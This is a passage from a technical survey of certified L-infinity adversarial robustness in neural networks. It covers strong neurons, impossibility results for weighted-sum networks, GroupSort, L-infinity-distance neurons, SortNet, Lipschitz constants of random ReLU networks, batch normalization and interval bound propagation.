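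Bochkanov concludes that a single ReLU neuron can't implement a robust AND and can at best be L1-nonexpansive. This is right for AND with outputs of exactly 0 and 1. For a neuron ReLU(w₁a + w₂b + c), an output of 1 at (1, 1) requires w₁ + w₂ + c = 1, and an output of 0 at (1, 0) requires w₁ + c ≤ 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives w₂ ≥ 1. By the same reasoning w₁ ≥ 1, so the absolute weights sum to at least 2, while the L-infinity condition allows at most 1.

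But he also says that an earlier design, L2-nonexpansive networks, fails to be L-infinity-nonexpansive because it uses weighted sums. That goes too far, because a weighted sum meets the L-infinity condition if its absolute weights sum to at most 1, as in (a + b)/2. However, the neuron (a + b)/2 cannot move its output from 0 to 1 when only one of its inputs changes.

### The strong neuron

Bochkanov builds minima and maxima into what he calls a strong neuron. With three parts, it computes

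min(maxⱼ w₁ⱼxⱼ, maxⱼ w₂ⱼxⱼ, maxⱼ w₃ⱼxⱼ, 1)

Each maximum detects one part of a shape in any of several variants, and the minimum is high only when all the parts are present. Most weights are zero, and the rest come from a short list of values. In the simplest case, every nonzero weight is 1, and the neuron is L-infinity-nonexpansive. With a longer list that includes weights up to 2, a perturbation can at most double in each layer, however many inputs the neuron has.

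A strong neuron can also separate images that a sum cannot. In Bochkanov's example, one image shows the whole shape at half contrast, and another shows only the top half, at full contrast. With one feature for each half, the feature values are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, so a neuron that adds the features with equal weights cannot distinguish the images. The minimum is 0.5 for the first image and 0 for the second.

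Since the weights are never negative, a strong neuron's output cannot fall when an input rises, so the neuron cannot respond to the absence of a feature. It cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, from x and y alone. Given 1 − x and 1 − y as additional inputs, a single strong neuron can compute XOR as min(max(x, y), max(1 − x, 1 − y)). Bochkanov's first layer, made of ordinary filters, supplies similar inputs by outputting the positive and negative responses of each contour filter as separate features.

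The network ends in an ordinary weighted sum for each class because separating classes often requires steep slopes, and strong neurons have fixed slopes. According to Bochkanov, this last layer is the only place where the network becomes significantly unstable.

### The price of averaging

A neuron that computes a weighted sum can keep the L-infinity bound and compute AND if it averages its inputs. With d inputs, the average is 1 if all features are present and 1 − 1/d if exactly one is missing, so a threshold halfway between these values separates the two cases. But lowering every input by 1/(2d) brings the average of the all-ones vector down to the threshold, so that vector is only 1/(2d) from the decision boundary.

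The next table compares three ways to compute the AND of 1,024 inputs, each with a threshold halfway between its two outputs. The last column gives the distance from the all-ones vector to the decision boundary.

| Function | Output, all inputs 1 | Output, one input 0 | L-infinity constant | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of the sum minus 1,023 | 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 1/2,048 |
| Average | 1 | 1,023/1,024 | 1 | 1/2,048 |
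| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

As with the single white pixel, averaging doesn't help, because it shrinks the perturbation and the evidence equally. For the common CIFAR-10 perturbation size of 8/255, an average can compute AND robustly for at most 15 inputs, while the minimum can do so for any number.

### Why other activation functions do not help

Zhang and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that a network can't achieve a better certified radius than one average, even with many layers and a free choice of activation function. They consider networks in which every row sum is at most 1 and the activation function acts on each neuron separately, with a slope never steeper than 1. The function may otherwise have any shape, and may rise and fall many times.

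The result concerns symmetric Boolean functions, which take d zeros and ones and depend only on the number of ones. Examples are AND, OR, majority and parity (whether the number of ones is odd). For every non-constant symmetric function, there is a set of labelled vectors on which no network of this kind has a certified radius above 1/(2d) at every point. The nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier has a certified radius of 1/2 on the same vectors, so the data do not cause the small radius.

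The proof follows many pairs of inputs through the network at once. For each input coordinate, it sums the absolute changes over all the pairs, and T is the largest of these sums. For a single pair, a neuron's output changes by at most the sum over i of |wᵢ| times the absolute change in coordinate i. Over all pairs, coordinate i contributes at most |wᵢ|·T. Since the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the neuron's output changes by at most T in total. This holds for every neuron in the layer, so the next layer's inputs also have totals of at most T, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the class scores.

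For AND, we pair the all-ones vector with each of the d vectors that contain a single zero. Each coordinate changes in exactly one pair, by 1, so T = 1. The changes in the two class scores then total at most 2 over all d pairs, so in at least one pair they total at most 2/d. The two vectors in this pair have different labels, so the difference between the class scores has to change by the sum of their margins, which is therefore at most 2/d. At least one of the two vectors then has a margin of at most 1/d, and by the margin rule that vector's certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

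The minimum violates this proof's central inequality. Its output changes by 1 in each of the d pairs, for a total of d, even though each coordinate changes only once. A weighted sum must divide its sensitivity among its inputs in advance, giving each 1/d if they all matter equally. The minimum changes by the same amount as whichever input is currently smallest. It is still nonexpansive because the effects of changing several inputs together don't add up.

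For other symmetric functions, the label changes when the number of ones goes from q to q + 1, for some q. The proof then uses all pairs of vectors that differ in one coordinate, where one vector has q ones and the other has q + 1. By symmetry, each coordinate is the one that differs in a fraction 1/d of the pairs, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The number of vectors this needs varies widely. AND and OR need d + 1, while majority with 20 inputs needs 352,716. Zhang and colleagues also prove a weaker version of the result, with a limit of 1/d, for which d + 1 vectors are always enough.

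The limit 1/(2d) can be reached exactly for any symmetric function, using one averaging neuron for each class. The activation function must zigzag with slope 1 or −1 between the possible averages, so that it is positive at averages with one label and negative at averages with the other. Parity can therefore reach the same limit as AND.

### Certified radius and true distance

The theorem limits the margin, and therefore the radius that the margin rule can certify when L is taken to be 1. It does not limit the true distance to the decision boundary. A network for AND of two inputs shows the difference. One hidden neuron passes on b, and another computes ReLU((b − a)/2). The output is one third of the first minus two thirds of the second:

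b/3 − (2/3)·ReLU((b − a)/2) = min(a, b)/3

All row sums are 1, so the theorem applies. Let one class score be this output minus 1/6, and let the other be the negative of that score. The prediction changes exactly where the minimum crosses 1/2, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 1/2 at all four corners. But the margin there is 1/3, which certifies a radius of 1/6, less than the 1/4 that averaging achieves.

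The missing factor of three comes from the Lipschitz constant, which the layers guarantee only to be at most 1. The whole network's constant is 1/3, and with this value the margin rule certifies the full 1/2. Zhang and colleagues expect that networks with a more carefully computed Lipschitz bound can avoid the limit in their result, though certification would be slower. The limit therefore applies to certificates that multiply row sums, and ordinary ReLU networks can represent robust AND and OR. Bochkanov gives the formula max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), which also breaks the row-sum condition as written, since the absolute values of the weights inside the ReLU sum to 2.

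### Order statistics

The 2022 paper extends the result from classifiers to functions with continuous inputs. An order statistic is the k-th largest entry of a vector. On vectors of zeros and ones, it is 1 exactly when at least k entries are 1, so the maximum corresponds to OR, the minimum to AND and the median to majority. Every order statistic is L-infinity-nonexpansive. But for d ≥ 2, every network with bounded row sums and activation functions of one variable has an error of at least

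1/2 − 1/(2d)

somewhere on the cube of inputs between 0 and 1, whatever its size.

The same pairs of vectors prove this. In at least one pair, the network's output changes by at most 1/d while the order statistic changes by 1. The errors at the two vectors therefore add up to at least 1 − 1/d, so one of them is at least half of that. With two inputs the error is at least 1/4, and with 1,024 inputs it is at least 0.4995. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so with many inputs the best network is hardly better. A suitably shifted average reaches the limit exactly, so the best network can be very simple.

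Anil, Lucas and Grosse had earlier shown that networks with norm-bounded layers and monotone activation functions cannot represent simple nonexpansive functions such as the absolute value, and they traced this to the activation function. ReLU, for example, has slope 0 for negative values, so it weakens the signal as well as the perturbation, and a constrained layer cannot amplify the signal again. A non-monotone activation function such as |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* proved that activation functions with three linear pieces suffice for functions of one variable, but left the case of several variables open. For the L-infinity norm, the theorem on order statistics shows that they do not suffice for two or more variables. A better activation function is not enough as long as weighted sums are the only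 way to combine different inputs.

The result does not carry over to the L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments suggesting that L2-nonexpansive networks may be expressive enough, but there is no proof for these networks either.

### GroupSort and MaxMin

One solution is to let the activation function compare neurons. GroupSort, introduced by Anil and colleagues, divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the values within each group. The row sums stay at or below 1, and sorting never increases L-infinity distances, so the whole network doesn't either. If a group contains all d inputs, one sorting step produces every order statistic.

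Sorting large groups is expensive, so in practice researchers mostly use groups of two. This version is called MaxMin, because it replaces each pair of values with their maximum and minimum. Each output now depends on two weighted sums, whose absolute weights can total 2. The quantity T from the proof can therefore double at every activation layer, and a network with M layers, of which all but the last have an activation, has an error of at least

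1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

for every order statistic. With 1,024 inputs and four layers, the greatest depth in the earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, this is 0.496. The error can only disappear from 11 layers onwards. For the maximum, 11 are also enough: a knockout tournament finds the largest of 1,024 values in ten rounds, and the last layer reads off the winner. Other order statistics need a depth proportional to log d, by a classical result on sorting networks.

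A MaxMin network needs a depth proportional to d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs. The proof first shows that the weighted sums contribute nothing. On inputs of 0 and 1, no neuron's output can vary by more than 1. A neuron whose absolute weights sum to at most 1 can vary by exactly 1 only if all the inputs it uses change fully and together, so it could use just one of them with weight 1 or −1. A neuron that varies by less can be removed. The network therefore reduces to a logical circuit of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.

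Such a circuit with M layers and one output contains fewer than 2^(M+1) gates. There are so many Boolean functions of d variables that most need on the order of 2^d/d gates, by a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1949 work. For most functions, M must therefore grow in proportion to d. With 1,024 inputs, most functions need roughly a thousand layers, however wide the layers are.

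### L-infinity-distance neurons

A different design drops the weighted sum altogether. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, introduced a neuron that computes

‖x − w‖∞ + b = max|xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

An L-infinity-distance neuron outputs the largest distance between an input xᵢ and the corresponding parameter wᵢ, plus a constant b. Changing each input by at most ε changes every distance by at most ε, so the largest distance also changes by at most ε. The neuron is therefore L-infinity-nonexpansive for every choice of w and b, and training doesn't have to constrain them. The neuron also needs no separate activation function.

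For inputs of 0 and 1, one neuron can compute OR over any selection of inputs and negated inputs. Setting wᵢ = −1 gives the distance xᵢ + 1, and setting wᵢ = 2 gives 2 − xᵢ. Adding b = −1 turns these into xᵢ and its negation, 1 − xᵢ. Setting wᵢ = 1/2 excludes an input, because its distance is always 1/2, too small to affect the maximum.

Two layers of such neurons can represent every Boolean function exactly, as the 2022 paper proves. Any Boolean function that is ever 1 is an OR of several ANDs, and an AND is the negation of an OR of negated inputs. For XOR, the two layers are:

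- first layer: h₁ = max(|x − 2|, |y + 1|) − 1 and h₂ = max(|x + 1|, |y − 2|) − 1;
- second layer: max(|h₁ − 2|, |h₂ − 2|) − 1.

If x = 1 and y = 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and the output is 1. If x and y are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, and the output is 0. Because the network is nonexpansive, a threshold at 1/2 gives a guaranteed radius of 1/2 around each corner. With two inputs, networks limited to bounded row sums and activation functions of one variable can guarantee a radius of at most 1/4.

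Two layers can also compute every order statistic, because the k-th largest entry is the largest minimum among all sets of k entries. The first layer needs one neuron for each such set, which is more than 10³⁰⁶ neurons for the median of 1,024 inputs. Deeper networks that imitate a sorting procedure need far fewer.

The 2021 paper had already proved that L-infinity-distance networks can approximate any single-output L-infinity-nonexpansive function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, with layers only two neurons wider than the input. The construction takes the maximum of many pyramids. For a target function g and a point p, the pyramid g(p) − ‖x − p‖∞ equals g at p and never rises above g, since g cannot fall faster than the pyramid does. The maximum approaches g from below as the points become denser. With d inputs, each between 0 and 1, a regular grid needs ten points along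 each axis, or 10^d pyramids, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The layers can stay narrow only because the network uses more depth to handle the many pyramids.

### SortNet

GroupSort and L-infinity-distance networks both rely on order statistics. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined them in SortNet, whose neurons compute

Σᵢ wᵢ · (i-th largest entry of σ(x + b)), with Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1

Here σ is an activation function with slope at most 1, and b is a vector of constants specific to each neuron. Each weight applies to a rank rather than to a particular input, so the first weight multiplies whichever entry is largest. If the first weight is 1, the others are 0, and σ is the absolute value, the neuron is an L-infinity-distance neuron. With suitable constants, a SortNet can also reproduce any GroupSort network on a bounded set of inputs. It is more flexible than GroupSort because each neuron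 can move an input to the top or bottom of its own ranking without affecting the other neurons.

Sorting all inputs separately for each neuron would take too long in training. The practical version fixes the weights as a geometric series, wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.3, the weights begin 0.7, 0.21, 0.063. A random mask replaces the sorting by setting each entry to zero independently with probability ρ, and the neuron outputs the largest remaining entry. The i-th largest entry is the output exactly when it survives and all i − 1 larger ones do not. This has probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1) = wᵢ, so the masked maximum equals the correct weighted sum on average. The entries must not be negative, and the absolute value ensures this.

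For entries of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the exact output is 0.7 + 0.105 + 0.0126 = 0.8176. A single random mask gives 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0, and the average over many masks approaches 0.8176.

After training, the network uses the exact weights for only the ten largest entries and drops the rest. With ρ = 0.3, the dropped weights add up to about 0.000006. The certificate stays valid because the remaining weights sum to less than 1.

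A positive ρ reduces how much a neuron can respond to a single input. When one of many absent features becomes fully present, a neuron with ρ = 0.3 can change its output by 0.7, whereas an L-infinity-distance neuron can change it by 1 and an average of d inputs by only 1/d. The 0.7 does not shrink as the number of inputs grows.

### What remains open about training and natural data

These theorems establish which functions a network can represent with well-chosen parameters, but not that training will find those parameters. The neurons with the best guarantees are hard to train. Most training methods compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjust all parameters accordingly. In an L-infinity-distance neuron, only the input with the largest distance affects the output, so training corrects only one entry of w at a time. When Zhang and colleagues trained such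 a network directly for the 2021 paper, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed during a full pass through the training data.

Their remedy is to train first with the Lp distance, to which all inputs contribute, and gradually raise p from 8 to 1,000 before switching to the L-infinity distance. The guarantee of a constant of 1 applies only after this switch. Before it, by the conversion between norms, a neuron with 5,120 inputs can amplify an ε-bounded perturbation by a factor of 5,120^(1/p), which is 2.9 for p = 8 and 1.009 for p = 1,000.

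Bochkanov could not train strong neurons well with gradient-based methods, and suspects that the minimum operation is the cause. Instead, he adds neurons one at a time. For each neuron, he starts with a promising feature A, searches for the feature B that makes min(A, B) best fit the remaining errors, adds a third feature, and finally widens each part with alternatives. In his example with 20,480 features and 15 connections, this reduces about 10⁵⁸ possible neurons to some 20,000 candidates. The search may miss better neurons, and it never revises a neuron after adding it.

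A large radius on the training examples does not guarantee one on new images either. The nearest-neighbour classifier has a radius of 1/2 on any labelled set of vectors of zeros and ones, but may be wrong about every vector outside that set. The 2021 paper bounds the error of L-infinity-distance networks on new, perturbed data. For a network with L layers of width W trained on n examples, the bound contains a term that grows like LW²/√n. With the six layers, 5,120 neurons per layer and 50,000 training images used for CIFAR-10, LW²/√n is about 700,000, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1. Unless the omitted constants are tiny, the bound is uninformative for networks of this size.

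It is also uncertain how much the impossibility results matter for natural images. Zhang and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that because AND and OR are perhaps the most basic classifiers, poor results on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, are unsurprising. But their proof depends on vectors with different labels that differ in a single coordinate, and images of different digits usually differ in many pixels.

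If the same pixels always separate two classes, a weighted sum can put all its weight on them without losing robustness, but it does badly when the deciding pixels vary from image to image. Suppose a classifier must tell an all-white image from images with at least k black pixels in any position. The average then has a radius of k/(2d) instead of 1/(2d). With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the average could withstand the commonly tested perturbation of 0.3 only if at least 471 pixels differed, while the minimum could withstand it if only one did.

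## How perturbations grow in random networks

A network reaches the bound of N^L·ε only if all its weights push the output in the same direction. Before training, the weights are random and roughly half are negative, so most of their effects cancel. How much this cancellation reduces the change in the output depends on who chooses the perturbation.

Suppose each input to the earlier neuron, which adds up 1,024 inputs with weights of 1, rises or falls by 0.01, independently and with equal probability. The squared change of the output is then the sum of 1,024 squares of 0.01 and the products of different changes, which are positive as often as negative and average to zero. The standard deviation of the change is therefore √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32, whereas the worst case is 10.24. A change of more than 1.6 has a probability of less than one in a million. A change of 10.24 requires all 1,024 signs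 to agree, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸.

If the weights are random signs, 1 or −1, then raising every input by 0.01 typically changes a neuron's output by only 0.32. But an adversary who knows the weights can raise the inputs with weight 1 and lower those with weight −1. The output then changes by 10.24 again, so random weights don't protect a single neuron.

Random signs do limit the growth of perturbations in deeper networks, because the adversary has only 1,024 signs to choose and can't match them to every neuron of a layer at once. Without activation functions, a network's output is a weighted sum of the pixels. With two layers of random signs, the combined weight of each pixel is a sum of 1,024 random signs, with a standard deviation of 32 and an average absolute value of about 25.5. The best perturbation matches the signs of these combined weights and changes the output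 by about 1,024 × 25.5 × 0.01 = 261.

| Layers | Random weights, random perturbation | Random weights, chosen perturbation | All weights 1, chosen perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| 2 | 10.24 | 261 | 10,485.76 |
| 3 | 327.68 | about 8,370 | about 10.7 million |

With random weights, each additional layer multiplies the effect of random noise by 32. Using weights of 1/32 and −1/32 would remove this growth. An adversarial perturbation has 32 times the effect of random noise in one layer and about 25 times in two or three, so the adversary's advantage does not build up with depth.

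### Lipschitz constants of random ReLU networks

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for ReLU networks in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each, and one output. The weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and their variance is 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output neuron. This is a variant of He initialization, a common way to set starting weights. The squared weighted sums in a hidden layer with input x then add up to 2‖x‖₂² on average, and ReLU removes half of that, so the squared L2 norm of the signal stays the same on average from layer to layer.

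For zero-bias networks, whose neurons add no constant to their weighted sums, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the Lp norm of the input is of the order

√(d·ln(eL)) for p from 1 to 2

d^(1−1/p)·√ln(eL) for p from 2 to infinity

"Of the order" means that the upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor that does not depend on d, N, L or p. Both bounds hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows. For the L-infinity norm, the constant is of the order d·√ln(eL). Since ln(eL) = 1 + ln L, going from one hidden layer to 100 raises the square root only from 1 to 2.4, while doubling the number of inputs d doubles the expression. The expression does not depend on the width N.

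Near a given input, each ReLU neuron stays either on or off, so the network computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. The proof uses the coefficients of this sum, called slopes. The L-infinity constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes at any input, and the L1 constant is the largest absolute slope at any input. At an input chosen independently of the network's weights, the neurons are on or off like fair coin flips, and the slopes behave like independent standard normal numbers. With 1,024 coordinates, the absolute slopes add up to about 817, their L2 norm is about 32, and the largest is about 3.4.

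An adversary who may also choose the starting input can look for one with steeper slopes. In any fixed direction, the slope changes noticeably between inputs on the unit sphere that are about 1/L apart. If M is the number of inputs that can be spaced this far apart on the sphere, ln M is of the order d·ln(eL). Since the largest of M independent standard normal numbers is about √(2·ln M), the steepest slope in that direction is of the order √(d·ln(eL)).

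This also explains the change at p = 2. For p below 2, a perturbation of given Lp norm has the greatest L2 norm when it changes only one pixel, where the two norms are equal. The steepest slope along a single pixel therefore gives √(d·ln(eL)), the same as for the L2 norm. For p above 2, the L2 norm is greatest when all pixels change equally, which for the L-infinity norm adds a factor of √d and gives d·√ln(eL).

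Under the L-infinity norm, a typical input is about as sensitive as the worst one, up to a factor of √ln(eL). But under the L1 norm, the largest slope at a typical input is only of order √ln d, so the most sensitive inputs are rare.

The upper and lower bounds match only in very wide networks, with N ≥ C·d·L⁶·ln(eL) for an unspecified constant C of at least 1. With 1,024 inputs and three hidden layers, this requires more than 1.5 million neurons per layer. The simpler result that the L-infinity constant is at least of the order d needs only N ≥ C·L²·ln(eL), because it follows from the slopes at a single input. For networks of ordinary width, the theory is therefore better at showing that they are sensitive than at putting an upper limit on their sensitivity. The lower bound in an earlier version of the paper lacked the factor √ln(eL). Dirksen and colleagues report that OpenAI's model GPT-6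 Astra drafted the proof that closed this gap, and that they checked and rewrote it.

Biases widen the gap between the bounds. The lower bound still holds, because far from the origin the biases hardly matter and the network behaves like its zero-bias version. But for common choices, such as normal or uniform biases centred on zero, the upper bound contains √L + √ln N instead of √ln(eL). With ten hidden layers, √ln(eL) is 1.8, while √L alone is 3.2. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves all slopes unchanged, so the proof only needs to cover the unit sphere. With biases, it needs to cover a ball whose radius grows like 3^L. In d dimensions, the square root of the logarithm of the number of points this takes grows like √(dL). It is not known whether the Lipschitz constant of deep networks grows this fast or the proof overestimates it. For a single hidden layer, the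 bounds match with any biases.

### How far this is from the worst case

The N^L bound assumes weights of up to 1, so a fair comparison has to use weights of the same size as in the random network. If every weight equals its standard deviation and is positive, the L-infinity constant is

d · (2N)^(L/2)

For 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, this is about 2.1 million, while the absolute slopes at a typical input of the random network sum to about 817. In sufficiently wide zero-bias networks, random signs thus replace the factor (2N)^(L/2) with one of order √ln(eL). A method that adds up absolute weights layer by layer does not account for this cancellation between positive and negative terms. At a width of 1,024, the absolute weights into a hidden neuron sum to about 36. Interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every neuron through the network,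 can widen its bounds by about this factor per layer at initialization.

Multiplying the L2 constants of whole layers also overestimates the growth. A random square layer with these weights has an L2 constant of about 2.83 (2√2), so the product for ten layers is about 33,000. But Dirksen and colleagues show that all the hidden layers together have an L2 constant of order 1 if they are wide enough. A layer stretches vectors by 2.83 only in particular directions, and its output seldom points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

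In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (2023), Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues had already shown that the L2 constant is of order √d for one hidden layer, but their upper bound on its average in deep networks still grew like (2√2)^L. Luo concludes from the product of the layers' L2 constants that larger networks start training with a larger Lipschitz constant. The product is larger in larger networks, but the constant itself hardly grows with depth in very wide zero-bias ReLU networks.

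### Growth relative to the output

How much these slopes matter for a classifier depends on the size of the change relative to the output. In a random zero-bias network, the output for an input x is typically about as large as ‖x‖₂, which is 16 for an image of 1,024 pixels with a root-mean-square brightness of 0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, changes the output by about 0.32, or 2%. An adversary who chooses the signs can change it by about 8.2, or 51%. If the sign of the output decides between two classes, the adversary can flip a typical prediction by changing each pixel by about 0.02, provided the slopes stay roughly the same as the input changes.

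For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the typical output is about 28, and the commonly used perturbation of 8/255 can change it by about 77. In general, the ratio of the change to the output is about 0.8·√d·ε/r, where r is the root-mean-square brightness. This ratio does not depend on the network's depth or width. Geuchen and colleagues note that the usual He initialization divides the Lipschitz constants by √d, up to a constant factor. It also scales the output in the same way, so the ratio is unchanged.

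By this measure, a random network is more fragile than the network of all-ones neurons that reaches the N^L bound. In the all-ones network, the signal and the perturbation grow by the same factor, so adding 0.01 to pixels that average 0.5 raises the output by only 2% at any depth. In the random network, the signal partly cancels, as random noise does, but a perturbation with chosen signs does not.

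Geuchen and colleagues describe a series of earlier proofs that a fixed input to a random network very probably has a small adversarial perturbation. The most recent, by Montanari and Wu, does not restrict the network's width and allows a broad class of activation functions.

### Batch normalization

Depth can matter much more when a network normalizes its signals. Batch normalization, which is commonly used to aid training, divides each neuron's values by their spread over a batch of inputs that the network processes together. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant can then grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches any vector.

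A batch is a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each layer multiplies this matrix by an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves all L2 distances, and then divides each column by its L2 norm. There is no ReLU or other nonlinear activation function. The distance between two batches is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the L2 norm of all its entries taken together. For every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C·e^(γm), where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m.

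Two neurons are enough to show the mechanism. Let their values be a and b, and let the next layer compute

0.949a + 0.316b and 0.949b − 0.316a

before normalizing. If a and b are equal for every input in the batch, the new columns are 1.265 and 0.632 times the old one. Dividing each column by its norm makes them equal again, and they remain equal at any depth. Now suppose that b differs very slightly from a. The divisors are still almost exactly 1.265 and 0.632, so the normalized values are

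0.75a + 0.25b and 1.5b − 0.5a

Their difference is 1.25·(b − a). As long as it remains small, it grows by a quarter in each layer and about 70,000-fold in 50 layers. This growth comes from dividing the second column by a number below 1, not from the orthogonal weights.

The general proof also compares two nearly identical batches. The columns of the first are linearly dependent, and no later layer can change that. The columns of the second are almost dependent, and suitable weights gradually turn them until they are nearly perpendicular. Soleymani and colleagues extend the result to batch normalization that also subtracts the mean. For ReLU, they add a constant to the normalized values, making them all positive so that ReLU leaves them unchanged.

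Like layer normalization, this idealized form has no finite Lipschitz constant even for a single layer, because its divisor can be arbitrarily close to zero. Software prevents this by adding a small constant to the divisor, but that doesn't stop the growth in the two-neuron example, where no divisor is below 0.63. Normalizing with fixed averages instead of the current batch, as networks usually do after training, doesn't stop the growth either. With fixed divisors of 1.265 and 0.632, each layer is an ordinary linear layer with absolute row sums of 1 and 2, and the difference between a and b still grows by a quarter each time.

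A perturbation can also grow larger than the margin. Soleymani and colleagues add a linear classifier to the network and find an input whose margin stays above a fixed value at every depth, even though an exponentially small perturbation changes its predicted class.

This does not contradict the bounds for random ReLU networks. Dirksen and colleagues study networks without normalization, and their result holds for almost every random draw of the weights. Soleymani and colleagues instead show that harmful weights and inputs exist, and they choose the weights to suit a particular pair of batches. In their experiments with two neurons per layer, the distance between the chosen batches grew exponentially with depth, while the distance between randomly chosen neighbouring batches stayed nearly flat. The choice of norm does not explain the different results, since the Frobenius norm is an L2 norm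 and Dirksen and colleagues also cover the L2 norm.

Soleymani and colleagues cite two results on networks with random weights and batch normalization. Yang and others (2019) found that gradients grow exponentially with depth in infinitely wide networks. Meterez and others (2024) found that networks with linear activations avoid this growth if the columns of the batch are far enough from linear dependence.

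Soleymani and colleagues also tested a trained network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, treating each image as a matrix of pixels. Noise that changed only the singular values of this matrix, and so added no new patterns of rows or columns, did much less damage than noise of the same energy added independently to each pixel. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the proof concerns dependence between neurons across a batch, while the experiment changes dependence between the rows and columns of a single image.

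### From initialization to trained networks

Results about random weights apply most directly before training. They can carry over to trained networks if training hardly changes the weights, as happens in some very wide networks. This is called lazy training. Dirksen and colleagues leave this extension to future work for ReLU. They cite a 2026 paper by Evangelidis and Krahmer that covers lazy training for smooth activation functions, with an upper bound that does not depend on the width but grows exponentially with the depth.

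Outside this regime, the cancellation may not last, because training adjusts all weights to the same errors, which makes them dependent on one another. Even small changes to the weights are enough to end it. In a hidden layer with 1,024 inputs per neuron, a typical weight is about 0.044 in size, and the weights into one neuron add up to roughly 1.4 or −1.4. If training adds 0.0044 to every weight, the average absolute weight rises by only about 0.5%, but the sum for each neuron rises by 4.5. An equal change at all inputs then grows about 4.5-fold in the weighted sums and has the same sign in nearly all neurons, so the next layer can amplify it again.

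Measurements on small networks also show that training changes the effect of depth. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares five fully connected ReLU networks of different depths, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. After training, both the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant rose with each layer beyond the second, roughly following a power law, though five networks are too few to show that this holds in general. At initialization, the lower bounds did not show this trend, and the paper concludes that studying initialization alone is insufficient.

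How the Lipschitz constant changes during training is still an open problem, according to Luo and colleagues. Luo's thesis models training as a random process and derives that the expected product of the layers' L2 constants grows without limit, even when training is close to convergence. As in the random networks, the product may grow much faster than the actual Lipschitz constant, and the margins usually grow during training too.

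## Bounds computed on given networks

After a network is trained, a program can bound how far a perturbation may move each neuron's value. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), describes the interval between a neuron's lower and upper bounds by its centre and its radius, which is half the interval's width. If each input may change by at most ε, the centres start at the input values and all radii start at ε.

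A linear layer with weight matrix W and constants b turns the centres c into Wc + b and the radii δ into

|W|δ

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new radius of a neuron is therefore Σ|wᵢ|δᵢ. If all its inputs have the same radius, this is the neuron's row sum times that radius, so row sums govern the growth. With row sums of at most 1, no radius ever exceeds ε, and IBP reproduces the bound for L-infinity-nonexpansive neurons. ReLU replaces a negative end of an interval with zero. This can narrow the interval but never widens it, and an interval entirely below zero shrinks to a point.

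At the last layer, the program bounds the difference between the predicted class's score and that of each other class. If every difference stays positive, no ε-bounded perturbation can change the prediction. The calculation needs two matrix–vector products per layer, about twice the work of an ordinary forward pass. Unlike the margin rule, IBP starts from a chosen ε, and its radii depend on the image, because the image determines which neurons ReLU switches off.

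### Lost cancellations

Suppose that a network has two inputs and two linear layers, both with the weights

W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

Each layer outputs the sum and difference of its two inputs, so the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each with radius 2ε. IBP then gives both outputs of the second layer a radius of 4ε. But these outputs equal 2x₁ and 2x₂, so their exact radius is 2ε. For the first output to rise by 4ε, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to rise by 2ε, which would require x₂ to rise and fall at the same time. IBP does not rule this out because it bounds each hidden neuron separately.

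Each further pair of such layers doubles the exact radius and quadruples the IBP radius. After 20 layers, the exact radius is 1,024ε, while IBP gives 1,048,576ε.

With a ReLU between the two layers, how much IBP overestimates the output radius depends on the input. Near the input (1, 0), both hidden neurons are on and the IBP radius is again too large by a factor of two. Near (0, 1), the second hidden neuron is off, both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, and the IBP radius of 2ε is exact.

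Some of the loss is avoidable. If the two outputs are class scores, only their difference matters. Subtracting two intervals of radius 4ε gives a radius of 8ε. If the program first merges the subtraction with the last layer, the difference is twice the second hidden neuron and its radius is only 4ε. This radius is exact, because 2x₁ − 2x₂ can change by 4ε.

Using the L2 norm also gives a tighter bound than plain IBP in this example. Each layer has an L2 constant of √2, so the product is 2, which is the exact L2 constant of the whole network. If each of the two inputs changes by at most ε, the perturbation has an L2 norm of at most √2·ε, so no output changes by more than 2.83ε.

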